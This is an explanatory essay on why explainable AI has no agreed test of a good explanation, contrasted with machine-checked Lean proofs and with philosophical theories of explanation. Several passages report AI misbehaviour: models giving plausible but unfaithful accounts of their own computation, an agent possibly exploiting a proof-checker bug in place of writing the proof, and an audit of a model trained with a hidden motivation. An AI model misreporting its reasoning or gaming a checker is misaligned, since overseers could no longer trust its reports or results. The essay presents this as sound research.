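# Why there is no agreed test of whether a machine has explained itself well enough

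## What it means for a machine to explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people how an AI system behaves and why it produced a particular output. This is difficult because nobody writes down the rules that a modern system follows. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that changes those numbers little by little until the network's outputs are good. An input enters the network as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the ones before it. Anyone who has the network can print out all the activations, but a reader can learn almost nothing from looking at them.

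A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and produces more text one token at a time. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, is one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for a general audience, admits that the developers do not understand how their models do most of what they do.

### Adding 36 and 59

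A simple addition problem shows what can go wrong when a model explains its own output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. When asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens to get 9.

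The researchers had also examined the activations. A single unit of a network usually does several unrelated jobs, so they built a replacement model, an approximate copy of the original made from 30 million simpler components. Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The team then drew a graph of which components had driven which others during the sum, and found two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the sum. A component for adding something near 57 fed a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed a component for sums near 92. The other route handled only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95, without either route carrying a one. The same components appeared in the graph for the version of the sum that included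 the follow-up question, so a change of method between the two does not explain the mismatch.

Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training adjusted its parameters toward right answers, using whatever internal method worked. On this view, the two abilities developed separately, so the model's explanation need not match how it adds.

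*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person reading it, and faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. The story about carrying the one is very plausible, since most readers would have given it themselves, but judging by the graph it is not faithful. The difference matters more in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the program reached its prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, they argue, the judge may be worse off than in any other case. They add that people cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading carefully, because anyone who needs the explanation does not already know how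 the model works and can only report whether it sounds right.

The verdict on the sum relies on a graph of the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a source of hypotheses about the real model, which they test by interfering with the real model's activations. The component for "6 plus 9", for example, also becomes active when the model has to work out the year of publication in a journal citation. In one successful test, they replaced it there with the component for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes.

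Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, is more doubtful. Working with Olmo-3, a much-studied open model, Dalton could tell from the activations whether a digit column was receiving a carry, but could not reliably control the carry by changing them. On 64 test pairs, one technique produced the complete answer that a changed carry should give in at most 12.5% of cases, and another never did. Dalton calls the Anthropic evidence suggestive and asks whether any addition mechanism found so far is the one the model uses or only something that accompanies it. Olmo-3 is a different model, so this does not overturn the finding about Claude. But it does show that the graph used to reject Claude's account is itself an explanation that needs checking.

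Researchers disagree even about what is wrong with the model's explanation of the sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups it with cases where the model's account leaves something out, and calls them all "lossy, not false". Lindsey and colleagues treat the same reply as a failure to describe the method at all. Both groups accept the same graph, but they lack a criterion, meaning a rule that settles, for any model and any explanation of it, whether the explanation is good enough. Mathematicians have a criterion for proofs, because a program can check each step against fixed rules and accept or reject the whole proof.

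Explainability research has scores instead of an agreed test. A score can show that one explanation did better than another on some measurement, but without an agreed pass mark it can't show that either is good enough. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to move towards scores. They argued that an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong about it somewhere, which means no explanation will be strictly faithful. But they also asked for a way to decide when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice, which would be a pass mark, and left that as a challenge to the field.

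### Four forms of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it influenced the output. If a model classes a film review as negative, the explanation may be the review with "dull" shaded dark and "the" left white. LIME, a popular tool of this kind, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simpler model's weights become the scores. These scores are easy to read, but they don't show what the network did with the words it relied on.

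Most people would expect an explanation to be reasons stated in words. When a model gives such an account of its own output, it is called a self-explanation. The reply about carrying the one is an example. A model can also write out its reasoning before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

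A language model reads its own earlier text as it writes, so a chain of thought can help produce the answer, which an explanation given afterwards cannot. But a chain of thought can still be unfaithful to the model's actual computation. When Claude reasoned its way to the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found active components for the square root of 64 inside the model. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, however, it described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of inside the model.

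Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, see reason to doubt self-explanations in general, because the model produces them by the same process as its answers and has no separate access to information about that process. People still rely on them. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, dated from April 2024 to June 2025. They estimated that 21.7% made a central claim that depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the computation. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

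A circuit is a part of a network said to produce a particular behaviour. The two routes for adding 36 and 59 are one example. A simpler one from Lindsey and colleagues shows how a circuit supports predictions. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude continues with "Austin". The graph showed components for Dallas activating components for Texas, which combined with components for "capital" to give "Austin". If that is right, replacing the Texas components with California ones should change the ending. When the researchers did this, the model's output became "Sacramento". Anthropic estimated that this kind of analysis takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words.

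The newest form of explanation translates activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which researchers insert into its input in place of ordinary tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that needs no questions. One copy of a language model turns an activation into English, and a second copy turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The reasoning is that nobody can grade the English directly, because nobody knows what an activation means, but if the original can be recovered from the English, then the English must have captured some of the activation's content.

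This is an example of a score that falls short of a criterion, because a description can help to rebuild the activation and still contain inventions. One description wrongly placed a phrase about a white jacket in the text Claude was reading. Anthropic can catch that kind of error by checking the text. Errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch because they can't be checked this way. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) expresses the worry that a description may pick out an activation without explaining it.

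Of these forms, only the reasons stated in words come from the model itself. A tool extracts feature attributions, circuits and translated activations, whether or not the model could have produced anything similar when asked. Translated activations are a borderline case because the translator starts as a copy of the model it describes. But that copy is trained separately to translate, and the model under study has no part in what it writes.

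### How far researchers agree

Researchers have complained for years that the field has not settled what it is looking for. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, only a set of tests resting on unstated assumptions. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, called agreed terminology and evaluation criteria "still elusive". Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *“Explanation” is Not a Technical Term*, suggested that this is because an explanation that serves one person may be useless to another. If a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, its developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, its passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage.

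The best recent evidence on how far researchers agree comes from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper that examined 617 papers on explainability from ICML and the two other leading machine learning conferences. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. About 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful, and 11% ran a study with human users. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, so at least about 45% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness without formally defining the goal.

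The surveyed papers date mostly from 2023 and 2024, before tools such as natural language autoencoders existed. The survey records what papers claim, so a test counted as a "faithfulness test" may be a poor one. To check the language model's coding, the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions about individual papers by hand and agreed with the model on 88%. That is barely more than one check for each of the 20 questions, and the 12% error rate is as large as the 11% figure the coding has to support. The exact numbers could easily be off. The broad pattern is more trustworthy because it barely varied between conferences, and formal definitions were even rarer in smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference. The survey also left out research on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

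Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a project. Fifteen of them (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight (23.5%) had not checked correctness. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations, and three were unsure. The most common check, which 15 people reported, was comparison with expert knowledge. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this measures plausibility, because a lung expert knows what a model should have looked at in an X-ray but not what it did look at. Three quarters of the respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, which may be true, but many of them had no way to tell. The sample was small and about 70% of the respondents worked in universities, so the percentages are weak evidence about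 industry.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They call the four jointly necessary, but they also concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model may reason badly and a faithful account would then have to report the bad reasoning. These two claims seem to contradict each other. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as usually necessary but rarely enough. For example, a rejected loan applicant might accurately learn that being younger would have changed the outcome, but could do nothing with the information.

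Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to settle definitions before developing new methods, but not everyone agrees, and they set out the objection themselves. Deep learning, the approach behind today's neural networks, advanced by trial and error, and the theory came later and is still unfinished. Explainability might develop the same way, with researchers building tools until agreement grows out of the ones that work. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning always had a clear signal of what was working, since predictions got measurably better and researchers converged on common benchmarks. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, gives the example of ImageNet, an image classification contest where everybody agreed that a better result meant progress in computer vision. Explainability has no such benchmark, so more methods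 would probably add to the confusion.

The reply is persuasive for the period the survey covers, but a signal of sorts has begun to appear. Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoders on a model deliberately trained to have a hidden motivation, and counted how often an auditor identified it. Auditors succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it, even when they had other tools for examining the model's internals. Tests like this have a known answer, and a research community could agree to compete on them. However, they measure whether an explanation is useful, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against taking a user's success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. An auditor can succeed with a description that gets most details wrong if its general theme is right. Anthropic's researchers look for themes in the descriptions and seek independent confirmation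 before they fully trust a finding.

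## How a mathematical proof is checked

Mathematicians have the kind of criterion that explainability research lacks, but it applies only to formal proofs, and most published proofs are informal. An informal proof is an argument for other experts, who can fill in the steps it skips. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede point out that such proofs often contain gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes. A formal proof includes every step. It is written in an artificial language with an exact grammar, and it starts from axioms, which are statements taken as given. Each later line must follow from earlier ones by a rule of inference, which specifies what kind of line may follow from which others.

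Checking a formal proof means comparing strings of symbols, so a computer can do it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the checking program as a verifier, V. It takes a statement and a candidate proof and returns one of three outputs: the candidate proves the statement, the candidate disproves it, or "?", meaning neither. A bad proof of a true statement also gets "?", so that output doesn't count against the statement.

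### A proof that 2 + 2 = 4

A very small formal language is enough to show the procedure. It has the symbol 0 and the symbol S, for "the number after", so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. It has two axioms about addition:

- A1: x + 0 = x
- A2: x + Sy = S(x + y)

There are also two rules. One allows a line that copies an axiom with any numbers in place of x and y. The other allows an earlier equation's right side to replace its left side inside another earlier line. Here is a proof of SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0, with the program's check of each line.

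| Line | Formula | Reason given | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) | A2, with x = SS0 and y = S0 | Make both substitutions in A2 and compare the result with line 1. They match. |
| 2 | SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0) | A2, with x = SS0 and y = 0 | Make both substitutions in A2 and compare. They match. |
| 3 | SS0 + 0 = SS0 | A1, with x = SS0 | Make the substitution in A1 and compare. They match. |
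| 4 | SS0 + S0 = SSS0 | Line 2, with a replacement from line 3 | Find SS0 + 0 in line 2, put SS0 there and compare. They match. |
| 5 | SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 | Line 1, with a replacement from line 4 | Find SS0 + S0 in line 1, put SSS0 there and compare. They match. |

The program then compares line 5 with the statement and accepts the proof because they are identical. If line 3 had been SS0 + 0 = 0, the substitution in A1 would have given a different right side, and the program would have output "?". The program makes these checks by substituting and comparing symbols, without using what they mean.

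### Lean and its kernel

Research mathematics needs a much richer language. The best known is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. They usually run search programs to fill in the details of a proof, or have an AI model write the whole proof, rather than writing out every step themselves.

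None of that software has to be reliable, because a program called the kernel checks the finished proof against Lean's rules. A faulty search program may fail to find a proof or produce an invalid one, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid proof. The kernel is therefore the only program people have to trust, and it is small enough for specialists to inspect closely and for others to rewrite from scratch.

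Kernels do have bugs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of them in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers by different programmers. Versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee depends on set theory, so users have to trust some widely accepted axioms instead of a program.

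### Four features of the check

The largest public test of this machinery was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. The zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It had 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that checks of both versions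 found no errors.

Mathlib contained a formal statement of the hypothesis before anyone checked the proof, and the community copied it into a separate file. Two independent tools then confirmed that the final theorem in Alpöge's library matched that statement exactly, so nobody had to judge whether the library had proved something close enough.

The permitted steps were also fixed in advance, so Alpöge could not add a rule to Lean by arguing that it was reasonable. Rubinstein scanned the source files for anything that could bring in an unproved assumption and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

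Checking was mechanical and took much less time than finding the proof. Alpöge's search lasted from 6 October to 16 November. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Rubinstein's strictest run on the short version, which used six kernels, took five hours of computer time rather than an expert's time.

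Finally, the verdict doesn't depend on who reads the proof or why, and no later argument overturns it. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. It doesn't depend on the reader's needs either, since a student and a cryptographer get the same answer from the kernel. Christiano and colleagues note that a verifier needs only one proof because "a single proof settles the question", whereas a heuristic argument supports a best guess that the next argument may change. If someone later discovers that a bug made the checker accept a proof it should have rejected, the proof was never valid, and the mistake was in the program.

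### What the checker leaves to people

A kernel can establish that a proof reaches its formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, one conjecture in a Lean list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function are simple, meaning that none of them counts more than once. The Lean version covers all zeros, including the trivial ones, and a comment explains that the trivial case is a classical result. The difference is therefore harmless, but a reader needs some number theory to recognize this.

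The statement of the Riemann hypothesis needed similar care. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that brought it into Mathlib. In Lean a function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a conventional value at 1, where it is normally undefined, and the formal hypothesis excludes that point. The Lean and Mathlib communities trust the statement because experts in Lean and number theory have carefully vetted it. This vetting relies on human judgement, but it covers one short definition and the theory behind it rather than 17 million lines. *Turing Agent* (2026), which describes an AI system for verifying research mathematics, treats comparing the formal statement with the original claim as a separate task.

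Axioms are also a matter of choice. One of Lean's three axioms allows a mathematician to pick an element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for doing so. Most mathematicians accept this, but some constructivists do not, because they want a proof that something exists to show how to find it. A kernel certifies only that a theorem follows from the stated axioms, and authors can add their own. On 29 November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann result to a wider family of functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiled and used exactly three declared external axioms, as Root.cz reports in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. These axioms stand in for theorems from the literature, and someone still had to check that they matched the theorems cited.

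For most of history mathematicians checked proofs without formalising them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that theorems come to be accepted through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, discuss it, teach it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose errors. They doubted that formal proofs about computer programs could gain the same trust, since nobody would want to read anything so long and dull. Their description of informal proof still fits most of mathematics, but their doubt about formal proof looks weaker now. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked the formalisation community to check one of his own proofs, because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the proof was confirmed to be correct after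 half a year.

The proof of the four-colour theorem brought on an earlier version of this argument. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that relying on a computer run had brought an element of experiment into mathematics. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) likewise says that earlier technology moved standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences. But William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true.

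### Valid proofs that do not explain

The Jacobian conjecture shows how much those two wants can differ. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to take one point, given by a few complex numbers, to another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points very close together always land in different places. According to the conjecture, any such map whose determinant is never zero can be reversed, so no two points land in the same place, however far apart they start.

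On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a map in three variables, found with the AI model Claude Fable, that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by arithmetic. For example, the last coordinate is given by 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃, which equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) and 0 at (0, 0, −1/4). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a check in another proof assistant, Isabelle, dated the day of the announcement.

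Tao called the verification extremely quick, but wrote a long blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), because the formulas on their own look like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, and all of them cancel. Tao rebuilds the map from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. This is why the map sends three different points to the same point. If the two factors share no root, pairs that are close to each other give different cubics, because a small change to the factors moves the roots only slightly and it stays clear which root came from the linear factor.

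The remaining step is to show that polynomial formulas can match a suitable collection of these pairs with ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why it works. His post therefore explains most of the counterexample and only verifies the rest, but a proof checker would treat both parts alike. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen try to explain something else. They use simple properties to derive which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients by calculation, but a proof checker cannot determine whether that explains them.

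The Riemann hypothesis is much further from being explained. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge spoke of presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and its 22 November version is 265 pages long. The guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof leaves no doubt that the theorem is true, but there was still no finished account that a number theorist could follow from start to finish.

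Some would not use the word "proof" until such an account exists. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement, which HeadTopics summarises in *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, show the same split. For the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, an unreadable Lean file would not count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought that high confidence in the result would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first. The dispute is largely about a word, since neither side thinks that passing the kernel supplies understanding.

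AI may also supply the missing explanations, and Tao expects it to get considerably better at exposition. But *Mathematics in the age of AI* describes exposition as a much "fuzzier" target than verification, and includes a warning that too much polishing by AI can leave a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. How clear a text seems would then be a poor measure of how much it teaches.

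Philosophers have tried to identify what makes some proofs explain their theorems. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. A proof by induction confirms the formula for n = 1 and then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Another proof starts with the list written twice, forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two lists total n(n + 1) and one list totals half that. A verifier would accept either proof, but many people feel that only the second shows why the formula holds.

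Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of the objects in the theorem and shows how changing that property changes the result. The proof that sums a list of consecutive numbers by pairing them from opposite ends fits this account well, because the same argument gives the new sum if the list goes up in fives instead of ones. Resnik and Kushner objected in 1987 that some proofs which seem explanatory fail Steiner's test. Philip Kitcher tied explanation to unification across proofs, which means deriving as many results as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. Hafner and Mancosu argued in 2008 that one mechanical procedure for settling every question in a field could score better on this measure than the proofs that specialists find illuminating.

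None of these accounts is generally accepted, nor is a later one by Marc Lange, who starts from what is striking about a result. If a theorem has a striking symmetry, for instance, a proof explains it by tracing the symmetry back to a similar one in the set-up. Lange holds that if nothing about the result stands out, it makes no sense to ask which of its proofs explains it. Unlike the validity of a proof, whether it explains the theorem would then depend partly on what people notice in the theorem.

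## Attempts to define a good explanation in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have had the same trouble with explanations of events, although their most influential definition made an explanation resemble a proof. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from true premises that include a law of nature. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The premises describe the thermometer and the water, and state the laws by which glass and mercury conduct heat and expand. It follows that the glass expands first and leaves more room for the mercury, which then heats up and expands more than the glass did.

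### A deduction that includes a law

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

- The description of the event must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include at least one general law, and the deduction must need it.
- Observation or experiment must be able to test the premises, at least in principle.
- The premises must be true.

They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises. But then an explanation could stop being correct when new evidence arrived. They preferred to say that such an explanation had never been correct, as with a faulty proof.

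To make the conditions exact, they wrote a definition for a simple formal language. An explanation has a general part T and a particular part C. Together these explain a sentence E about particular things if they meet three requirements:

1. T is a true general theory, and C is a true statement about particular things.
2. E follows from T and C together.
3. It is possible to verify C without also verifying E or refuting T. More exactly, some set of basic sentences (simple statements such as "Everest is a mountain", or denials of them) is compatible with T and implies C but not E.

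The third requirement rules out a problem case that Hempel and Oppenheim themselves identified. Let T be "all metals are good conductors of heat", let E be "Everest is snowcapped", and let C be "if it is true that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat well if it is metal, then Everest is snowcapped". Logicians count "if p, then q" as true whenever q is true, even if p is irrelevant to q, so C is true. T implies that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat well if it is metal, so T and C together imply E. But for anyone who accepts T, the only way to verify C is to check that Everest has snow, so C fails the third requirement.

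Hempel and Oppenheim had no definition of what counts as explaining a law. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Newton's laws, and that deduction explains them. They also follow from a statement that joins them to Boyle's law about gases, but this deduction doesn't explain them, since the statement already contains them. Hempel and Oppenheim could not find a rule that separates the two cases.

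They also failed to separate laws from statements that are true only by accident. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, the philosopher Salmon compares the statement that no gold sphere has a mass above 100,000 kg with the same statement about enriched uranium. Both have the form that the definition requires of a law, and both may well be true. But only the uranium statement is a law, because a few kilograms of enriched uranium are enough for a runaway chain reaction, while nothing in physics prevents anyone from making the gold sphere.

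### How gravity came to explain the snow on Everest

The requirement about verifying C turned out to be too weak. In *Hempel and Oppenheim on explanation* (1961), Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague proved that the definition still lets in almost anything. Roughly, if any true theory and any true sentence about a particular thing share no words for properties or relations, some consequence of the theory counts as explaining the sentence. Salmon gives a simplified version of their construction, which also works for Everest.

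Start from the law that everything is subject to gravity. The explanation then consists of two sentences:

- T′: for any two things x and y, either x is subject to gravity, or if y is a mountain then y is snowcapped.
- C: if the Eiffel Tower is subject to gravity or Everest is not a mountain, then Everest is snowcapped.

T′ is true because its first alternative always holds, and C is true because Everest is snowcapped. To deduce the snow, put the Eiffel Tower for x and Everest for y in T′, and go through the possible cases:

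1. The Eiffel Tower is subject to gravity. Then the "if" part of C holds, so Everest is snowcapped.
2. Everest is not a mountain. Again the "if" part of C holds, so Everest is snowcapped.
3. The Eiffel Tower is not subject to gravity and Everest is a mountain. Then the first alternative in T′ fails, so the second must hold, and Everest is snowcapped.

C also passes the test of separate verification. The basic sentences "the Eiffel Tower is not subject to gravity" and "Everest is a mountain" make the "if" part of C false, which makes C true without settling whether Everest has snow. The two sentences contradict the original law but are compatible with the weaker T′, which is why the construction needs T′. So, under the definition, a consequence of universal gravity explains the snow on Everest.

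One of those two basic sentences is false. In *Explanation Revisited* (1961), Kaplan identified this as the loophole, because the definition required only that some possible set of facts verify C. Under his repair, C must be a plain list of true basic sentences, and the theory must explain E piece by piece. In 1963, Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair, which forbids E from implying any of the separate clauses of C. But *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970) showed that a very similar trick defeats the definition even with Kim's additions.

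Salmon regarded the damage as technical, and Kaplan's version does stop the construction. But the repairs relied on people's intuitions about what explains what, which didn't settle every case. Suppose a law explains why some object is green. Kaplan had to decide whether it also explains why the object is "round or green", when the deduction starts from the fact that the object is round. He admitted that his intuition about such cases was unclear, and chose the answer that made the theory work best. A program can't settle which definition to use, though it can check explanations against one that someone has chosen.

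### The flagpole and the theories that followed

No repair to the logic helps with another kind of counterexample. Salmon collects several of these in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, and the best known is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. If a pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the pole's shadow has length s = h / tan θ. Deducing s from h and θ explains the length of the shadow. But the same law gives h = s tan θ, so we can also deduce h from s and θ. That deduction is equally valid and its premises are equally true, yet hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains the height of the pole.

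A sound deduction can fail to explain its conclusion. People can deduce from a sharp fall in a barometer that a storm is coming, but low air pressure causes both. Astronomers can deduce a lunar eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week after it happens, but those later positions don't explain the eclipse. Sailors before Newton knew how the tides follow the moon and could have deduced high water from it, but they had no explanation of the tides. These deductions seem to lack something to do with causes.

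Salmon's first alternative, statistical relevance, dropped the requirement of deduction. It holds that an explanation lists the factors that change the probability of the event. This solves the barometer problem, because once the air pressure is known, the reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm. The flagpole problem remains because relevance runs in both directions. In a field of flagpoles, a long shadow makes a tall pole more likely, and a tall pole makes a long shadow more likely. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe the account as thoroughly statistical and not necessarily causal, and Salmon later turned to causal mechanisms.

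Kitcher's test of unification, which favours explanations that derive many results from few patterns of argument, applies to science as well as to proofs. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an eclipse can be derived from later positions of the sun, moon and earth as well as from earlier ones. A single pattern that derives earlier positions from later ones covers as many facts as the usual pattern, so unification alone gives no reason to prefer the explanation that starts from the past. Eric Barnes pressed this objection in 1992.

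James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) handles the flagpole case much better. It says that one thing explains another if intervening on the first would change the second. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow with another lamp does not change the pole. Much of the work on circuits in neural networks uses this idea, including the experiment that swapped Texas for California. The account has difficulty with explanations that involve no possible intervention. In Marc Lange's example, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3, and nobody can intervene on that fact. Applied to a neural network, the account also counts too many things as explanations, since changing almost any activation will change the output at least slightly.

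Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that philosophers had been wrong to look for a relation between a theory and a fact. An explanation, he said, answers a question, and the context determines what the question is. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than Eve, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. The context also determines what kind of answer is relevant. In van Fraassen's story of a man who builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will reach a particular terrace, the shadow does help to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on what a context may treat as relevant. His definition, too, therefore lets almost anything explain almost anything. For example, if someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on the day he did, and the context makes the positions of the stars relevant,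 then astrology supplies an explanation.

Schuster and Boge respond to this history by accepting several kinds of explanation, each suited to different purposes. Salmon came to think that formal definitions like the one from 1948 were bound to be inadequate. Bromberger had tried to start from the questions people ask, but Salmon quotes him as admitting that his account did not "make explicit the criteria that make correct explanations correct explanations".

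### Shared values without an algorithm

Another approach is to list the qualities that make one explanation better than another. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn named five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that two scientists who both accept the whole list can still reasonably choose different theories, because the qualities are imprecise and often conflict.

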